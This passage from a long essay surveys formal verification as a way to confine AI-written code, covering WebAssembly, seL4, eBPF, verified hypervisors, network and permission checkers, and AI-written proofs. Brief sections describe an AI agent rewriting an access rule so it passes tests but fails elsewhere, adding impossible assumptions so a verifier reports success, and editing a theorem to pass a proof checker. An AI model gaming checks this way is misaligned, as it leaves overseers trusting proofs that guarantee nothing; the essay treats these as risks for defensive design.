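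The working group had written its rules on paper and asserted that they were sound. When Watt tried to prove this in Isabelle, he found a trivial counterexample to the draft's statement of progress. He also found several other faults in the official specification, some of which made the type system unsound. One of them was in the interface to the host, which is the module's only exit and which the group's original paper had not formalised. The working group corrected these errors before the standard came out in 2019. So even a small language, designed by experts with proof in mind, had mistakes in its first definition.

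Watt, Rao and colleagues, in *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, proved soundness again for the final standard in two proof assistants. They also dealt with three parts that the earlier work had left to unverified code: decoding the binary file, arithmetic, and *instantiation*, the stage at which the host allocates a module's memory and connects its imports. Instantiation matters most for a sandbox because it determines which operations are on the list. The Isabelle version has a verified instantiation program. The Coq version covers decoding and arithmetic, but when the paper appeared it still lacked a proof that its instantiation program was correct.

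People maintained the WebAssembly standard's prose, formal rules and other documents by hand, so these could become inconsistent. *Wasm SpecTec* (2023) describes a tool that generates them all from one source, much as K does for other languages.

### What the standard leaves open on purpose

Apart from calls to the host, Watt found only two sources of nondeterminism in the language. One is `grow_memory`, the instruction for requesting more memory. Whether a request succeeds depends on the real machine's free memory, which the model leaves out, so the semantics has two rules for the instruction, and either may apply at any time. In one, the memory grows and the program receives the memory's old size. In the other, nothing changes and the program receives −1. A proof about a program has to cover both cases, so a program that uses the new memory without checking that it got any cannot be proved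 to work.

The other is NaN, short for "not a number", which is the result of a calculation such as 0 ÷ 0. Many bit patterns represent NaN, and the standard lets engines choose among them. This usually makes no difference, but a program can store a NaN in memory and read its bytes back as a whole number, which may differ between engines. The model allows a set of patterns, so a proof cannot rely on any particular one. Murray and van Oorschot criticised the ARM model for using a fixed constant for results that can vary, a mistake this model avoids.

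The soundness theorem is about the language, and an engine still has to implement that language correctly. *Characterizing and Detecting WebAssembly Runtime Bugs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) collected 311 bugs in WebAssembly engines from developers' reports. *WRTester* (2023) found new ones by running generated programs on several engines and comparing the results. Most of the new bugs came from instructions that the engine implemented wrongly, and some came from errors in boundary checks or type conversions. Many engine bugs only crash the program, but a wrong boundary check can be much worse because it can let the program reach memory outside the sandbox.

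### seL4: from a specification down to machine code

seL4 can enclose programs written in any language. It is a *microkernel*, an operating-system kernel that contains only what must run with full control of the processor. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

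The processor's memory hardware stops a program from accessing memory that the kernel has not made available to it. For everything else, the program needs a *capability*, a token that names one object and what its holder may do with it. The kernel stores these tokens, so programs cannot forge them. A program without a capability for the network driver cannot contact it. Each program can therefore use only its own memory and the capabilities it holds.

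The central proof is a chain of refinements:

behaviours(binary) ⊆ behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does but not how. For example, it can record which capability derives from which in a simple table, while the C code uses a linked list. People proved the right-hand step with Isabelle, largely by hand. For the left-hand step, an automatic tool compares the compiled kernel with the C code. The tool must repeat this comparison for each new binary, whereas CompCert's developers proved a theorem about their compiler once and for all. But the comparison lets the seL4 developers use the ordinary GCC compiler without trusting it. Heiser notes that the tool's model of the processor comes from the formal definitions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets.

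The chain allows people to reason about the kernel by looking only at its specification.

The kernel has to be small because, according to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The original proof needed 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years, not counting work on the reusable tools, and ARIA puts it at about 27.

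### Integrity, confidentiality and noninterference

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allows one program to read another's data. The seL4 developers therefore proved security properties of the specification too.

*Integrity* means that programs change only what they are allowed to change. In simplified form, suppose that program p acts and the state goes from s to s′. Then for every object x that p has no authority to modify,

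x has the same value in s′ as in s

If this is true of every step, it is true of every run.

*Confidentiality* is harder to state, because nobody can see in a single run whether an output depends on a secret. The definition has to compare two runs. Let s ≈ t mean that states s and t look the same to a particular observer, though they may differ in anything hidden from that observer. The state includes the code and data of every program, and step(s) is the state that follows s. A deterministic system has the property of *noninterference* if, for all states s and t and every number of steps n,

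s ≈ t implies stepⁿ(s) ≈ stepⁿ(t)

Changing the secrets never changes what the observer sees. Proving this for one step is enough, because the states after that step again look the same to the observer, and the same argument applies to the next step.

Suppose customers A and B share a server, and the kernel gives both of them memory from a common pool. In state s, B has used almost all of it, and in state t, B has used none. A cannot see the pool, so s ≈ t. But if A then requests memory, the request fails in s and succeeds in t, so A learns something about B. This violates noninterference even though A never read any of B's data. seL4 avoids this problem because it has no common pool. Heiser explains that a program has to supply memory from its own share for any object it has the kernel create.

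Refinement can also break noninterference. For example, a specification might let a call return either 0 or 1. This specification leaks nothing, because the possible results are the same whatever the secrets are. Code that returns one bit of B's password is a correct refinement, because every result is 0 or 1, but it leaks that bit. Nondeterminism is therefore a safe way to model an unknown choice when proving that something bad never happens, but not when proving that nothing leaks. A confidentiality proof must either remove from the specification any choice that the observer can see, or show that the code makes that choice without using secrets.

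The theorems also depend on the system's configuration. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between *domains*, to which the kernel gives separate periods of processor time, but not between every pair of programs. On some platforms, a verified program configures the system from a written description.

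Not every platform has every proof. This table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with its *seL4 News*, which announced in 2026 that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was complete, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which lists the processors for which the proofs extend to the binary.

| Processor | C matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C |
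|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No | No | No |

Each "yes" applies to particular kernel settings on a particular board. The proofs also cover only one processor core, although work on several cores is in progress.

### How the assumptions have held up

seL4's list of assumptions contains more than the assembly code, startup code and working hardware mentioned earlier. The proofs assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. They treat the kernel's own use of virtual memory less rigorously than the rest, so human error is possible there. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or must have drivers that someone has verified. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information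 can flow. The developers say outright that this is false, because the proof does not cover timing.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the startup code and the assumptions about hardware. This evidence comes from the project itself, but it is what one would expect if the proofs work.

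The proofs assume that cache maintenance and switching between programs work correctly, but in July 2026 the developers fixed two faults in that code. Both affected verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates one critical because it allowed a program with certain permissions to crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm processors. The other could let one program change another program's value in a processor register. For the next release, the developers audited the code that the proofs leave out, and they thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

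### eBPF: a checker without a proof behind it

Linux handles untrusted code very differently. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel itself, for example to filter network traffic. Because a bad program there could damage the whole system, the kernel examines each program as it loads. Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) explains that the kernel tries to prove the program will end without crashing. It rejects any program for which it cannot prove this.

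Roughly, the checker follows the paths through a program and tracks the range of values each variable could have. Say a program uses a one-byte number i to pick an entry from a table of 16. The checker's range for i is 0–255, so it rejects the program. If the programmer adds a test that i is less than 16, the checker narrows the range to 0–15 on that path and accepts the program.

WebAssembly usually checks a memory address when the program uses it, but the eBPF checker tries to show before the program runs that the access is safe. That makes programs faster, but if the analysis is wrong, there may be nothing to stop a bad access. The checker also has to find the safety argument itself, which is harder than checking a finished proof, so it is a large program with many places for mistakes. No one has proved that the whole checker accepts only safe programs. Trail of Bits found that developers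 could not tell whether a program would pass without trying it on a running kernel.

A bug in the checker may make it reject a safe program, which is a nuisance, or accept an unsafe one, which then runs inside the kernel. Language models found more than 100 bugs in the checker by writing informal correctness proofs, which no proof checker tested, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

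Checking a program also achieves little if the kernel then runs a different one. Sitnicki's *eBPF can't count?!* describes a 2019 case at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in which a program subtracted 1 from 2^32 and got 2^64 − 1. The program was correct, but for users without administrator rights the kernel replaced the subtraction instruction with a series of others, which gave the wrong answer. An exact model of the program as written would therefore have mispredicted the machine's output.

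### Verified hypervisors

A *hypervisor* divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine is a sandbox that can run a complete operating system. Cloud companies use hypervisors to keep their customers' software separate.

Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and later made it available on all its servers with Graviton5 processors. It is a small part of Amazon's hypervisor, written in Rust, and the only part with access to customers' data. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. As with a microkernel, the engineers moved the dangerous powers into a component small enough to verify.

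Becker, Chong and colleagues, who presented the work at a conference on theorem proving in 2026, describe about 330,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle. They prove three kinds of property:

- The verified operations do what their specification requires, always finish, and cause no memory errors.
- A virtual machine's state stays hidden from observers, except for information that it is allowed to release.
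- Operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

The confidentiality property is a form of noninterference that allows exceptions. Strict noninterference would be useless here, because a virtual machine that could never reveal anything could not send a web page.

In December 2025, Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* announced functional correctness "for all operations", but later accounts describe narrower coverage. Becker and colleagues list the proofs as covering the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and part of the handling of *aborts*, which occur when a memory access fails. Proofs about the management of attached devices and the virtual interrupt controller are still to come. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, an Amazon engineer, likewise limits the coverage to the calls that start, run and shut down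 a virtual machine, and adds that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The proofs therefore cover only the source code, while seL4's also cover the binary on two kinds of processor. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

A virtual machine can call the hypervisor, and it can also read and write memory at addresses that the hardware translates using tables the hypervisor controls. A model of the calls alone would omit the memory accesses that isolation is meant to control, so *A Formal Specification of the NOVA Microhypervisor's ABI* treats both as events. Modeling memory accesses takes more work because one processor core may be using a table while another changes it.

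The company Neutrality is building another hypervisor, Atoll, on top of seL4. According to the seL4 Foundation, Atoll extends seL4's correctness proof to isolate customers' workloads from each other on ordinary commercial hardware.

### Attackers against verified vehicles

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. A team of professional attackers first took control of an ordinary small drone. Engineers then rebuilt its software with formal methods. The attackers had six weeks with the new version and its source code, and did not find a way in.

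A later trial used Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. seL4 separated the parts of the software on the helicopter's mission computer. This time the attackers started with full control of a section that ran Linux and handled a camera. They could disrupt that section but could not reach the systems that flew the helicopter. ARIA cites the programme as its most famous evidence that verified systems can withstand intense attack. In 2021 DARPA invited people at the DEF CON hacking conference to try to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised it.

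Starting the attackers inside one section was a good test of a sandbox because it assumed that the untrusted code was already hostile. The result is also evidence that the proofs' assumptions held on a real machine, which the proofs themselves cannot establish. But the attackers had only a few weeks, years before AI systems became good at finding flaws, so their failure shows that an attack was difficult but doesn't rule one out.

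### What the proof covers when an AI is inside

Large AI models usually run on graphics processors, which can write directly to memory. seL4's proofs do not cover such devices unless someone has verified their drivers, and none of its verified configurations models the hardware that restricts which memory devices can access. For now it is easier to run the AI model on a separate machine and put only the code it writes into the sandbox. The proofs then apply to the sandbox's limits on that code, but not to the machine that runs the model.

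For the code that answers customers' messages, a sandbox proof shows that the code affects the outside world only through calls to `read_message` and `send_reply`. The proof has to hold for any code, so the model doesn't restrict the order or contents of the calls, and it doesn't guarantee that each customer gets only one reply. The company can fix that by having the host refuse a second reply to the same message. The rule is then part of a short program written by people, who can prove that it works whatever the AI's code does.

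The choice of which operations to allow therefore matters as much as the sandbox's isolation. A sandbox that lets the code run any command on the server adds almost no protection. If the code has to pay bills, an operation that pays any amount to any account leaves the AI to decide who gets paid and how much. If the operation pays only invoices that an employee has approved, the company can prove that no unapproved payment goes out.

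Connecting sandboxes can bring back the danger. One sandbox might read emails from strangers and pass summaries to another, which approves invoices. Each performs only its listed operations, yet a stranger's email could now lead to a payment. A keynote in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) makes the general point that a whole system can be unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proven. The remedy is to model the connections too, which is possible as long as they are also software.

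A sandbox proof does not show whether a permitted output is harmful. If `send_reply` accepts 1,000 bytes, there are 2^8,000 possible replies of full length. The model describes exactly how each would leave the sandbox, but not whether its advice is good or what a customer will do after reading it. Restricting the code to yes-or-no answers helps, because the company can then consider the consequences of both. But twenty such answers already allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a company that wants to answer customers' questions in full sentences cannot use a sandbox this restrictive.

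## Networks and access rules, closed and open

Sandboxes on different computers exchange data over a network, and the network's settings determine which sandboxes can reach each other. The data travels in *packets*, each of which begins with a *header* that gives its source, destination and other delivery details. Routers forward packets according to tables, and firewalls drop packets that break a list of rules. People or their software wrote all these tables and rules, so an exact model is possible in principle.

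There are too many possible packets to check one by one. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues) uses a simplified header with five fields: 8 bits for the protocol, 32 each for the source and destination addresses, and 16 each for the source and destination ports. (A port number identifies a service on a computer, such as 443 for encrypted web pages.) That makes 104 bits, or about 2 × 10^31 possible headers. A machine that checked a billion billion headers a second would need about 640,000 years, so network tools reason about sets of packets instead.

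### Routers as functions on headers

Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, ignore what the fields mean and treat a header as a plain string of bits. They model each device as a function

T(h, p) = {(h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), …}

Here a packet with header h arrives at the device's socket p and leaves with header h₁ through socket p₁, and so on. The device drops the packet if the set is empty and sends several copies if it has several members. Another function describes the cables, and we can follow a packet through the network by applying the two functions in turn. Together they define a transition system like the one for the login service, except that each state consists of a header and a location.

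The method follows many packets at once by using patterns of 0, 1 and x, where x stands for either bit. A simple bit-by-bit comparison of two patterns gives their overlap. For example, 1001xxxx and xxxxxx10 overlap in 1001xx10. If one pattern has a 0 where the other has a 1, they have no packets in common.

Kazemian and colleagues illustrate this with 8-bit headers and a small network between computers a and b:

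| Device | What it does | Headers still on their way to b | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer a | Sends anything | xxxxxxxx | 256 |
| Router A | Forwards headers that start with 1001 or 0011 | 1001xxxx, 0011xxxx | 32 |
| Firewall B | Passes headers that end in 10 | 1001xx10, 0011xx10 | 8 |
| Router C | Sends one group straight on and another to D | 10010x10, 10011x10 | 4 |
| Address translator D | Changes the first three bits of its group to 010 | 10010x10, 01011x10 | 4 |

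Only four headers can reach b. Running the functions backwards shows that a must have sent a header of the form 1001xx10. The same steps work for 104-bit headers, because the effort depends mainly on the number of rules. In the worst case, each device splits every pattern into many pieces, but Kazemian and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in real networks, which are meant to let most traffic through.

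The method was tested on Stanford University's backbone network, which had 16 routers, 10 switches, more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. A laptop took 151 seconds to build the model and 560 seconds to search it for loops. The search found that packets for ten addresses could circulate between two virtual networks. Each virtual network had a protocol that prevented loops within it, but not loops that crossed between the two.

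In normal operation these loops stayed hidden because switches store each computer's location, but the loops could appear when a stored entry expired. Kazemian and colleagues had deliberately left those entries out of their model, so it allowed more behaviour than the network showed that day. This was an advantage here because the extra behaviour included the loops.

In another test, they imitated a typing error in the rule that discards traffic for unused addresses, so that it covered only 65,536 of the 262,144 addresses in a block instead of all of them. The tool found that packets for some of the other addresses would bounce between the university and its internet provider, and it identified the forwarding rule responsible.

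Both results describe the tables at one moment, so engineers have to repeat the analysis whenever the tables change, and they may miss a fault that appears and disappears between checks. *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, a follow-up, addresses this for networks with a central controller, where software can check every proposed change.

### Batfish: predicting the tables from the settings

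Routers build most of their tables themselves by exchanging information about which destinations they can reach. A tool called Batfish simulates this exchange from the routers' settings files, so engineers can examine a change before they make it.

In *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, Fogel, Fung and colleagues applied Batfish to two large university networks whose operators knew of no faults. Batfish reported 191 violations of three general consistency rules, one of which is that a packet must not arrive by one route and be dropped on another. The operators agreed that 119 were undesirable. Most of the others were deliberate, as when a department could not afford a second cable, but some came from a wrong assumption in Batfish's model about virtual networks.

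One of the faults was a misspelled name in a router's settings. The router was supposed to accept only the route announcements on a certain list, but the settings referred to a list that did not exist. The router's software treats a missing list as permission to accept every announcement, so one department could have diverted traffic meant for the others. A model in which a missing list blocks every announcement would not have revealed the fault.

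Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, say that details of this kind caused most of their modelling errors. Manufacturers often do not document what a router does with unusual settings. The developers now build small test networks with the manufacturers' own software and compare its behaviour daily with Batfish's predictions. They say this has greatly reduced errors but does not guarantee the model is right. Although people made these rules, the developers have to discover some of them by experiment, as a biologist would. Unlike a biologist, they can repeat the experiment exactly and as often as they like.

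Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Batfish now stores each set of packets as a *binary decision diagram*, which tests one header bit at a time and merges equivalent branches. Brown and colleagues tested Batfish on 11 real networks. For the largest, with 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes, a laptop could build the model and answer 100 questions about it in five minutes.

Some networks can settle into more than one stable state. For example, two routers may each prefer to send traffic through the other, and the outcome depends on which one receives a route to the destination first. Batfish computes one stable state, so that engineers see the same answer each time. Checking that state does not cover the others.

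The specification can be unclear too. Brown and colleagues point out that "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four meanings. It could mean that every computer in A should reach every computer in B, or only that at least one computer in A should reach one in B. An engineer can get a definite answer to each version from an exact model, but may ask about the wrong one.

### Amazon's network and permission checkers

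Modeling networks is easier for Amazon than for Batfish's developers because Amazon writes the software that runs its customers' virtual networks. Its tool Tiros combines a snapshot of one customer's network with a general definition of how Amazon's network components work. A solver can then check, for example, whether anyone on the internet can log in to any of the customer's machines. Tiros sends no packets, so it doesn't disturb the network.

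Backes and colleagues timed it on 10,000 randomly chosen customer snapshots from December 2018. The faster of two solvers took 1.4 seconds in a typical case and 2.6 seconds in the worst. It also handled 100,000 machines on most of their artificial test networks, but one network with only 10,000 machines took almost an hour because it had so many different paths.

A path through the network does not by itself give a program permission to do anything when it arrives. Amazon's authorization engine makes that decision by combining several kinds of policy. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give an example in which a user role called Ace, in account 111, wants to read a file that belongs to account 222. The engine's answer depends on two policies:

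| Does the file owner's policy admit account 111? | Does account 111 let Ace read the file? | Engine's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Allow |

In the last row, the owner's policy never mentions Ace, but the engine allows the request because account 111 can pass its own permission on to Ace. A tool that checked separately whether each policy lets Ace read the file, then combined the results with a simple "and", would wrongly predict a refusal. Amazon already had a tool for analysing one policy at a time, and Barnett and colleagues added a model of how the engine combines policies.

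They compared this model with the engine on about 1,500 cases, which covered the possible combinations of policy types and outcomes, and the two agreed every time. They also wrote a program that followed Amazon's public documentation, and the tests found two unusual situations that it handled incorrectly. Amazon has since changed the documentation. The tests show the risk of building a model from a manual when the code is available. However, agreement on 1,500 cases does not prove that the model always matches the engine, and the tests assumed that the model of single policies was correct.

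### A rule with a gap of 944 ports

Companies also write access rules in Google's Common Expression Language (CEL). In August 2026 Google released a verifier for it that uses the Z3 solver. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a rule whose author assumed that every request would use either a low port or a high one:

```
request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80
```

The symbol `||` means "or". To find out whether the condition always holds, the solver looks for a port that makes both halves false:

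80 < port ≤ 1024

The solver returns port 81, one of the 944 ports in the gap, which runs from 81 to 1024. Tests with ports 22, 80 and 8080 would all have passed. A port chosen at random from the 65,536 possibilities falls in the gap only 1.4% of the time, and a hundred such tests would all miss it in about 23% of cases. The solver checks every port at once, as in the symbolic run of the transfer program.

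Google's reason for releasing the verifier is that AI agents now write and rewrite such rules, and an agent may produce a rule that fits the existing tests but fails on other inputs. In one of its examples, the original rule allows ports 80 and 443 in the production system (the one that serves real users) and nowhere else:

```
(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
```

An agent might shorten this to

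```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL applies `&&` ("and") before `||`, so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. Testing both ports in production and port 80 outside it would show no difference. The verifier reports that the rules differ and gives port 443 outside production as an example. Brackets around the two port conditions make the rules equivalent again.

In this kind of check, the old rule serves as the specification, so nobody has to write another one. But if the old rule was wrong, the new rule will pass only if it is wrong in the same way. For a new policy, people have to state the limits themselves. In Google's example, a policy must deny any request that lacks approval and does not come from an administrator. The verifier found that one policy broke this limit because its first condition admitted privileged workloads to production without checking for approval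 or administrator status.

An agent that can edit the policy should not be able to edit the limits. A limit has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this must be true". If an agent adds an assumption that no request can satisfy, the verifier will correctly report that the limit holds, but the result will be worthless.

CEL's design makes these proofs easier. Google built it so that expressions run in time proportional to their length, cannot change any data and cannot express every possible computation, so there are no endless loops to analyse. But companies can add their own functions, and the verifier may have no information about what these do. When a possible fault depends on such a function, the verifier reports "Inconclusive". It also searches some nested data only to a depth the user sets.

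### Messages that arrive late, twice or not at all

Access rules apply to one request at a time. Many services, though, consist of several computers that must agree with each other, and the messages between them can be lost, duplicated or arrive out of order. A model in which every message arrives once and in order would be wrong about any real network.

Suppose a program asks a payment server to pay a supplier 50 dollars. The server pays, but its reply gets lost, so the program asks again and the server pays twice. To prevent this, the program numbers each request and uses the same number when it repeats one. The server keeps a set S of the numbers it has already handled and ignores any request whose number is in S.

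To prove that this works, we can model the network as a set M of every message that anyone has sent. At each step, the network may deliver any message in M, and the message stays in M afterwards. This one rule covers all four faults. A message that the network never picks is lost, and one that it picks much later is delayed. It can pick the same message twice, and it can pick messages in any order. The invariant is

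amount paid = 50 × (number of members of S)

If the delivered request is already in S, nothing changes. If it is new, the server pays 50 dollars and adds the request to S, so both sides of the invariant rise by 50. The invariant therefore holds whatever the network does.

It also depends on the server paying and recording the number in a single step. If the server can crash after paying but before recording the number, it may restart with no record of the payment and pay again. The model only shows this error if it includes crashes.

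*Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, 2015) is a framework for such proofs in the Coq proof assistant. A developer chooses which faults the model includes, such as computers crashing at any point or the network reordering, dropping or duplicating packets. The developer can first prove a program correct for a well-behaved network. Verdi can then add a mechanism, such as numbered messages, with a general proof that the program's guarantees carry over to a less reliable network. Wilcox and colleagues used Verdi to prove that an implementation of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data on several computers, behaves like a single computer that handles one request at a time.

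Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research verified two working systems in *IronFleet*. One uses a method called Paxos to keep identical copies of a service on several computers. The other stores data across many computers and lets them hand parts of it to each other. As with seL4, the proof is a chain of refinements. It runs from a short specification, through a description of the protocol, to the code.

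The proofs treat each step of a computer's code as if it happened all at once, although steps on different computers can overlap in time. For this to be valid, each step must finish receiving messages before it starts sending any. Any overlapping run then has the same result as some run in which the computers take turns, so a proof that covers every turn-taking run also covers the overlapping ones.

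IronFleet's proofs include *liveness*, meaning that the system eventually does what a client asks. Safety properties, such as never paying twice, hold even if the network loses every message, but the system can't carry out a request it never receives. A liveness proof therefore needs a stronger assumption about the network, for example that a message sent repeatedly eventually gets through.

These fault models cover accidental network failures but not deliberate attacks. Neither Raft nor Paxos can tolerate a member of the group that sends false messages, so the proofs assume that every member runs the verified program. A company can ensure this on its own computers, but not on the internet. Researchers later found bugs in verified distributed systems at the points where these systems relied on unverified software.

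### An unknown flaw in someone else's server

In an online discussion of the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter described what changes when a program can contact strangers' computers. The commenter strongly favours code that carries its own proof. Such proofs can already show that a C program never writes past the end of an array, and the commenter expects that proving a program's complete behaviour will become practical. A proof of this kind would also protect the program against most attacks.

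But suppose that somewhere on the internet a server runs version 5.1.32 of MySQL, a widely used database, and that this version has a flaw nobody knows about. A series of ordinary-looking requests would trigger it. How could anyone prove that a program will never send that series? The two kinds of proof make very different claims:

- **My program is secure:** for every sequence of messages it receives, my program stays within its specification.
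- **My program is harmless:** for every computer it can contact, that computer stays within the limits its owner wants.

Proving something about a program alone requires a model of only that program. Proving that it won't harm other computers also requires a model of every computer it might contact and a definition of harm to each. A commenter points out that no proof checker contains the code of every other system on the internet. One could instead require the program to have no effect on anything, but then it would be useless.

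The commenter accepts that someone could simulate the MySQL server perfectly, flaw included, so the argument does not show that software is impossible to model. The modeler lacks a list of the computers involved and their exact software.

A natural reply is to assume the worst of every remote party, which works well for the first claim. When Fogel and colleagues analysed one of the universities, they assumed that each department would announce every route the central network would accept, and found that the student dormitories could hijack another department's traffic.

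The same assumption makes the second claim impossible to prove. If a remote server may do anything, it may break down on receiving even a simple greeting, so the only program that passes the test is one that sends nothing. Nondeterminism therefore does not help us establish how our own actions will affect others, though it is useful when we do not know what they will do to us.

Restricting the program's destinations is more promising. According to Backes and colleagues, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses Tiros to prove that new network designs leave no path for an attacker to take data out. A company could prove in the same way that an AI agent's packets reach only two of its own servers. "Every computer it can contact" would then mean two computers with known software. If one of them runs MySQL, the company could in principle include MySQL's code in the model, and the flaw would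 then prevent a proof that the server stays within its limits. Modeling MySQL would be an enormous task, since it is far larger than seL4. Letting the agent send only a few fixed queries, and studying those, would take less work.

The restriction has to cover indirect routes. If one of the permitted servers forwards email, the agent can affect strangers without sending them packets directly. Tiros handles one such case. Under its rules, someone who can log in to one machine, and from there to another, can reach both. A general proof would need a model of everything the permitted servers pass on.

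Companies may also prefer to list permitted websites by name, which is harder to analyse. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* states that Amazon's path-checking service does not support firewall rules based on lists of domain names. *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths* describes this service as using the Tiros model.

The burden of proof could instead fall on the receivers. If each server's owner proved that no sequence of messages could push the server outside its limits, senders would not have to prove that they were harmless to it. Tegmark and Omohundro make a related proposal, that powerful hardware run only proven code. Replacing the world's existing servers would take a long time, and until then an agent with open internet access can reach many that have no such proof.

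A short list of allowed destinations may be acceptable for an agent that works on a company's own servers. But an agent that searches the web, compares prices and books a hotel needs to contact computers that nobody has listed in advance. The company can still prove what its own machines will do and which operations the agent may use, but it can't prove that every server the agent contacts will be unharmed.

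## How much of the modelling and proving AI can do

Most of the proofs described so far took experts years to write by hand. ARIA's figure of about 27 person-years for seL4's 9,300 lines of code comes to one or two lines verified per working day. CompCert took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof. Even at Heiser's lower estimate for seL4, verifying an operating system with tens of millions of lines would take more than ten thousand person-years.

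AI has made some of this work much cheaper, but not all of it.

### Four tasks

A verified system needs a world model, a specification, code and a proof. The transfer program from earlier shows what each task demands of an AI:

- **World model:** the AI has to state the rules of the language, including the rule that sums wrap round at 256. If it gets that rule wrong, nothing inside the model will reveal the mistake.
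- **Specification:** the AI has to work out what the program's owner wants. "The total stays the same" is a poor answer by itself, because a program that never transfers anything also satisfies it.
- **Code:** the AI has to think of the test `t <= 255 - b`, which cannot wrap round.
- **Proof:** the AI has to find the argument that the total is conserved, including any invariant it needs.

The checker rejects a wrong proof, and no valid proof exists for wrong code. But if the model or the specification is wrong, every check may pass even though the AI has proved something about a different machine or goal.

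### Are the rules really given?

Modelling software is supposed to need much less scientific judgement than modelling biology, because software's rules already exist. This is largely true of the projects described below. They all used verification tools with a programming language's rules built in, so nobody had to discover by experiment how operations such as addition behave.

However, some systems have no formal semantics yet, and Batfish's developers had to find some router rules by testing. According to ARIA, researchers are also still working out how to model several processor cores that share memory.

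Programs also call operations that a verifier cannot inspect. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean proof assistant, describes a tool by Google engineers for verifying unsafe Rust, which is code that bypasses the language's usual safety checks. For an opaque operation, the developer writes an *axiom*, a statement of what the operation requires and does, which the verifier accepts without proof. Each axiom is a small piece of a world model. The tool's designers intend it for AI agents, so an AI may also write some of the axioms.

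AI-written formal models can also be correct yet very hard to prove anything about, as *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns. For example, an AI could define 8-bit addition as a circuit of logic gates instead of as the remainder when the sum is divided by 256. Both definitions give the same results, but with the circuit, the short algebra for the transfer program would become a long argument about carried bits.

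None of the projects below tests whether AI can write the semantics of a whole programming language. The closest evidence is the experiment by Schwoebel and colleagues, in which a small language model's programs became much less accurate as the number of rules grew. Stronger models would surely do better, though nobody has measured by how much.

An AI can skip most of the work of discovering how a software system behaves, but writing the specification still requires somebody to decide how it should behave. Keles points out that algorithms, protocols and data formats typically have formal specifications, while most software has none. Metz, a New York Times reporter, similarly contrasts software with mathematics, whose rules people settled long ago.

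### Finding a proof and checking one

Suppose a proof has 30 steps, and ten moves look plausible at each step. That gives 10^30 possible sequences of moves, nearly all of which fail to prove the theorem. Finding one that works takes skill or luck, but a simple program can check it with 30 small tests, regardless of where the proof came from.

An untrusted AI can therefore fail a thousand times and waste only computing time. It can also use the checker's error messages in its next attempt.

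AI can now write machine-checked proofs on a very large scale. Dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote one of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that another company's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. That is 80 times the length of seL4's original proof, although lines in different proof languages are not strictly comparable. In both cases, the agents could follow theorems and proofs that mathematicians had already published, but a program seldom comes with either.

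The proof checker also has to be correct. Lean and Isabelle use a small core program to check each step of a proof, while many tools for verifying code rely on automatic solvers such as Z3, which are much larger programs. ARIA expects AI-driven proof search to find whatever flaws exist in proof checkers, and it has offered to fund teams that verify the checkers. The essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that a false Lean "proof" will survive scrutiny by people and AI within a year.

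Even a perfect proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes its stated theorem. An AI that is allowed to edit the theorem or add axioms can pass the check more easily than by proving the original theorem.

### From short programs to benchmarks that no longer challenge AI

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can do *vericoding*, which means writing both code and proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on about 6,900 of them, usually with five attempts each. They reported another 4,006 tasks separately because the specifications were weaker. The tasks used Dafny, which has a built-in verifier; Rust, with the Verus verifier; and Lean.

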